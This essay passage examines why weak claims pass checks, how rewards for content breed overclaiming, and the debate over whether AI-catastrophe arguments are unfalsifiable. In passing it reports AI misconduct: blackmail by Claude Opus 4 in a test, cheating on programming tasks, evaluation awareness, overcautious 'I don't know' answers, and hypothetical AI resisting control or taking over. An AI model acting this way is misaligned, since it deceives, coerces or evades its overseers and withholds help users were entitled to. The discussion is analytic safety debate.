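None of these methods has produced a useful score for an explanation of a large language model's overall behaviour. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the Center in 2026, gives an example in *Returning to ARC*. Anyone can generate random mathematics problems and measure how often GPT-5.6 solves them, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works. The null explanation and the full list of weights are both available, but no explanation of intermediate length predicts the rate.

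Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations exist even for models of this size, but less likely than not that researchers can find them using about as much compute as it took to train the model. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that the Center doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". Christiano gives the Center about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

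## Whether this is one failure, and when a weak claim is right

An empty set of accounts balances, a biography of Joe Biden scores well by repeating that he is human, and an alignment map fits an algorithm to an untrained network. In each case a claim passed a check and nobody learned much. A short argument suggests why this keeps happening:

1. People accept a claim when a check or a grader finds it correct.
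2. Almost any claim has a weaker version that is at least as likely to be correct.
3. Whoever makes the claims wants people to accept them.
4. Claims therefore drift towards saying less, unless something rewards content.

The argument fits some cases well, such as language models that were trained with a heavy penalty for errors and learned to say "I don't know" even to questions they could answer. It fits others badly, and different premises fail in different cases.

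### Where the premises fail

It is close to a theorem that a weaker version of a claim is at least as likely to be correct, since a painter's birth can't be less likely to fall in a given decade than in a particular year of that decade. Only a claim that is certain to be true has no weaker version. But a claim can be more likely to be true without being more likely to be accepted. A multiple-choice test doesn't accept "B or C" as an answer, and Yaniv and Foster's participants often preferred a precise answer that was slightly wrong to a broad one that was right.

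Many graders reward boldness. The usual tests of language models, for example, encourage guessing, so the models' claims drift towards saying too much. This doesn't contradict the conclusion, which makes an exception for graders that reward content, but it does narrow the argument's scope. We should expect vagueness where graders punish errors and ignore content, and bluffing where they reward content and ignore errors. Where a check relies on the subject's own answer, even a false claim can pass, so nobody needs to weaken it.

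Much of the interpretability work lacks the motive in the third premise. A researcher who says that a network adds numbers by carrying a one has made a specific claim and has not retreated to safer wording. The problem is a permissive alignment map, which would have fitted rival algorithms too. A researcher who badly wants a positive result may be slower to notice this, but the map is just as permissive whatever the researcher wants. Similarly, the hardware engineers whose specifications passed vacuously were looking for bugs and had nothing to gain from an empty pass.

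The argument can rely on selection instead of motive. Even researchers acting in good faith will accept a disproportionate share of empty hypotheses if those pass their test more easily than others. Suppose they test 100 hypotheses, 10 of which are empty because they would fit any network. If all 10 pass, along with 9 of the other 90, more than half of the accepted hypotheses are empty, although only a tenth of the proposed ones were.

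Selection still doesn't explain what goes wrong with a clean evaluation result. "The model gave no harmful reply to these 520 prompts" may be an accurate and complete report of what happened. In that case, nobody has weakened a claim. The mistake comes when a reader concludes that the model is safe to release, which is a much stronger claim that the evidence doesn't support.

### A common symptom with different cures

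These cases do share something. Each claim would probably have passed even if the thing people cared about had been wrong.

| What passed | What would also have passed | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that balance | Accounts with every transaction deleted | Require the original transactions |
| "Born between 1901 and 2000" | The same answer from a model that knows nothing about the painter | Reward specific answers |
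| An algorithm that fits a network | A rival algorithm, or a random network | Restrict the maps and test them on new cases |
| No harm on 520 prompts | A model that causes harm once in 10,000 prompts | Use stronger tests, and try them on models with planted faults |

The shared diagnosis is useful because it suggests a way to look for trouble before anyone knows the cause, which is to check whether a known bad case passes. Engineers do this when they replace "granted" with "false", software developers when they damage finished work, interpretability researchers when they randomise a network's weights, and auditors when they train a saboteur. These groups developed similar methods for different problems, which is some reason to think the resemblance is more than verbal.

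But it doesn't show what to do next, and a fix for one problem can cause another. Penalising errors discourages bluffing but can stop a model from answering. Allowing only linear maps rules out many false discoveries but may miss a variable that the network stores in a curved shape. Adding prompts helps when an evaluation is too small, but not when the model recognises that it is being tested.

Whether a claim says too little also depends on what people want to know. "The model sometimes refuses a request" looks empty only to someone who wanted to know whether the model refuses dangerous requests. It is therefore reasonable to call all of these cases one failure when describing the symptom, but misleading to suggest that they have one cause or one remedy.

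### When saying little is right

A weak claim can also be the best one available. In *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) defends such claims through a dialogue about a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money. Its salesman promises that new investors will get back 144 percent of their money in two years, as earlier ones did. An opponent says the scheme might or might not collapse by then. The salesman calls this unfalsifiable because neither outcome would refute it. But if the chance of collapse is 50 percent, a forecast of 0 percent is no better just because it is easier to refute.

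Yudkowsky makes the same point with a coin. The theory that it always lands heads has an even chance of being refuted on the next toss, while no single toss can refute the theory that it is fair. That is no reason to assume that coins found in the street always land heads. The fair-coin theory can still be tested over a long run, since it implies that 1,000 tosses will almost certainly produce between 450 and 550 heads. Likewise, a forecaster who gives cautious probabilities may say little about any one case, but a long record could refute the forecasts.

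Weak claims are harder to defend when they leave out what people most want to know. The upper bound of 0.57 percent on a model's rate of harm, based on 520 prompts that produced no harmful replies, is weak because the evidence is weak. A clinic that sends the model 200 similar prompts a month can still use it to estimate that it should expect at most about one harmful reply a month. A regulator who needs a rate below 1 in 100,000 can see that the test was too small, and should ask for better evidence rather than bolder wording.

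An "I don't know" can be useful too. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the chatbot's best guess would be right 70 percent of the time. It replies that it doesn't know and that a pharmacist can check. The reply contains no information about the medicines, so it would score zero for content. But if the pharmacist is right 99 percent of the time, the user is much better off asking, even before counting the harm a wrong answer could do. Scoring rules that give abstention a fixed zero leave out this benefit because they don't account for what the user does next. The reply is much less useful if the chatbot gives it to every medical question, because the user then can't tell which questions the chatbot can answer well.

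A commitment that sounds weaker may even rule out more in practice. "We will never release a dangerous model" sounds far stronger than "We will give an outside evaluator 30 days with each new model before release, and publish the evaluator's report." But the first promise doesn't define "dangerous", so the company could release almost anything and say that it had kept its word, whereas anyone could find out whether it had given the evaluator 30 days. The second promise doesn't make a model safe, because the company could publish a damning report and release the model anyway. It is still worth having if such a report would drive away customers or prompt a regulator to act.

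A weak claim is right when the speaker has no evidence for a stronger one that would matter to the listener's decision. A developer that has measured a 3 percent rate of harm but reports only that the rate is "below 10 percent" has told the truth but withheld information its readers needed.

### How rewards for content buy overclaiming

A rule that always favours stronger claims would punish honest developers and could tempt others to exaggerate. Suppose a company can publish one of three upper limits on its model's rate of harmful replies. The table gives the company's estimate of the chance that each limit is true, and the average reward for publishing it under three schemes. Under the two schemes that reward content, a limit earns one point for each factor of ten, so the limits are worth 6, 4 and 2 points. A false claim earns nothing if auditors catch it, but earns the full reward if they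 don't.

| Published limit | Chance it is true | One point if true | Points for content, auditors catch every false claim | Points for content, auditors catch half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20% | 0.20 | 1.20 | 3.60 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 70% | 0.70 | 2.80 | 3.40 |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 0.99 | 1.98 | 1.99 |

If only truth counts, the company does best with the limit of 1 in 100. Rewarding content as well makes 1 in 10,000 the best choice, which seems a fair balance. But if auditors catch fewer than about 56 percent of false claims, the same reward makes 1 in 1,000,000 the best choice, even though the company thinks that limit is probably false.

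A penalty of the right size can correct this. Deducting 1 point for each false claim that auditors catch would make 1 in 10,000 the company's best choice again, while deducting 10 would lead it to choose 1 in 100 again. Rewards for content therefore work best where false claims are easy to catch, as with birth years. They are riskiest for rare harms, where people most want strong claims and a test of ordinary size would usually miss the error.

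### The charge that AI doom is unfalsifiable

In the debate over whether AI will cause a catastrophe, each side accuses the other of relying on evidence that would fit any outcome. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that AI trained with anything like current methods will develop goals that nobody intended, and that once it is powerful enough, it will kill everyone as it pursues them. A review on the law and policy site Lawfare calls this thesis unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system.

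Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, go further. They founded the AI company Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They object that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable", though they don't ask for proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that its training didn't include, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

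Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that such reasoning could make anyone look suspicious. For example, a coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be generous or planning to poison everyone, but without specific evidence of a plot, the poisoning theory is implausible.

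"Everyone dies" excludes almost every possible future, so the objection must be that the evidence for it fits other outcomes equally well. A colleague's cookies are also weak evidence of good intentions, since a poisoner would bring them too. People eat them because they know from long experience that very few colleagues are poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent AI, so the cookie analogy assumes the low prior probability that Yudkowsky and Soares dispute. The analogy works better against the idea that today's models are already hiding murderous plans, because some of them would probably have revealed those plans across so many conversations.

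The two sides also disagree about what AI's known misbehaviour shows. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases such as blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in a test, cheating on programming tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say these cases fit their theory of "alien drives" much better than the theory that making AI nice is easy. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is recognisably human. Both points can be right, because the list counts against the view that making AI nice is easy but does little to show that AI's drives are alien rather than human.

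*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply by S.K., offers a better candidate for an alien drive: the unexplained fascination with spirals that GPT-4o and some Claude models have shown. S.K. adds that human drives would be little comfort, given what people have done to one another. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay similarly says that a superintelligence with ordinary selfish human preferences could also be disastrous. If so, even a decisive test between alien and human drives might not settle whether an AI would be dangerous.

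Another commenter there defends arguments from logic. If the theory is that AI will behave dangerously only once it is very capable, we should expect not to see such behaviour in weaker systems. The commenter also complains that sceptics dismiss experimental examples as artificial. A sceptic who discounts every experiment on those grounds, and is reassured by every year without an incident, has also made their view very hard to refute.

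### What current AI can show about future AI

Some people who expect a catastrophe argue that current AI provides almost no data on the systems they fear. They worry about AI that could model the world, plan in private and act on the plan, as people do. On this view, language models are safe because they can't do this, and the same inability limits what they can achieve. Researchers trying to remove the limit would also remove the safety, and might not notice because they still thought of the result as a slightly improved language model. Studying today's models would then reveal little about the new system, just as studying the computer opponents in old video games revealed little about language models.

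Critics object that this divides AI too neatly into two kinds. Any AI able to write essays and follow instructions might have needed strong goals of its own, as animals have, and might have worked only in exchange for something it wanted. Language models did not turn out that way, which is some evidence about how ability and dangerous goals go together, even if the pattern changes in more capable systems. Well-designed experiments can add to that evidence.

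The argument also included a forecast that language models would not make great scientific discoveries. Systems built on them have since solved major open problems in mathematics. A defender could admit that the forecast failed, or could reply that it doesn't cover these systems because they have additional training and tools. That reply is legitimate if the defender said in advance which systems the forecast covered. If defenders can change which systems it covers after each surprise, no result could count against the argument.

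Much of this disagreement is about how likely current models would be to behave this well if later ones were going to be dangerous. Suppose two people both start with a 50 percent chance that future AI will be safe, and both think that if it will be, there was a 90 percent chance of a record as good as today's. The first expects bad goals to show early, and gives such a record only a 30 percent chance if future AI will be dangerous. The second expects weak models to look harmless either way, and gives it 85 percent. If both apply Bayes' rule correctly, the same record raises the first person's probability of safety to 75 percent and the second's to only 51 percent.

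In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the salesman claims to rely on observation alone. Yudkowsky's main point is that predicting future payments from past ones requires a theory about the person running the scheme, since a fraudster would also have paid the early investors. The salesman is a caricature, though. A later review of the dialogue found nobody who was arguing in 2024 that AI companies hadn't killed everyone yet and therefore never would.

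Barnett and colleagues' theory is that AI will pass through a long stage in which it can sometimes resist control but can't take over the world, much like a large company such as Microsoft. Developers could find and fix problems during that stage, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that methods tested only on weaker AI will have to work the first time on AI that could kill everyone. Researchers could get evidence on this by planting bad goals in a series of increasingly capable models and recording how often ordinary use reveals them. That would give them a measured rate to replace the guesses of 30 and 85 percent.

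### Forecasts that can lose

Two theories that predict the same events for the next few years cannot be tested against each other in that time, and neither side can fairly hold this against only the other. But a theory that commits to nothing in the short run loses credibility relative to a bolder theory whose forecast comes true. Suppose one theory gives each of four outcomes for next year a 25 percent chance, and another gives one of them 70 percent. If that outcome occurs, the odds shift towards the bolder theory by a factor of 2.8. People who expect a catastrophe can avoid this loss by making the same short-term forecasts as everyone else, but then those forecasts can't support their theory either.

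A common defence is that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the path. In a discussion of *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, one commenter notes that people can't predict the individual moves of the chess program Stockfish but can predict that it will beat them. Another commenter accepts that such cases exist, such as chemical reactions that settle into a known equilibrium, but points out that chemists have strong theoretical and experimental reasons to expect it. Stockfish also has a long record of wins. The defence therefore shows that it's possible to predict the end confidently without predicting the path, but it doesn't supply the reasons for confidence.

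Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* applies a similar standard to numerical estimates of extinction risk. During the COVID pandemic, researchers fed data on hospital admissions into models and could compare the results with actual deaths. No such model connects laboratory findings about deceptive AI to a "15% chance of extinction". The objection applies equally to very low estimates. One sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum puts the chance of a single being dominating all others within ten years below 0.001 percent, and says that this upper bound is "just a guess". The same sceptic offers to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines or their supposed implications, and so could at least lose money by being wrong.

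Forecasts with dates are easier to score. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes two by safety researchers. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI would disrupt normal life within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a major war. Wennerberg complains that such warnings reach the public either in an oddly casual tone or buried under dry qualifications, but the qualifications can add content. "More than 10 percent" could mean 11 or 99, while Shlegeris gave a rough figure, a deadline and a description of what would count.

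If the year passes without such a disaster, the odds favoring Shlegeris's view over the view that it had almost no chance fall by only a fifth. Five such years in a row, each with a fresh forecast of 20 percent, would cut those odds to about a third of their starting value. A disaster would settle the matter at once, but too late to be useful. To learn faster, both sides would need to publish numerical forecasts of smaller, earlier events in advance, such as how often models will evade their overseers in next year's tests.
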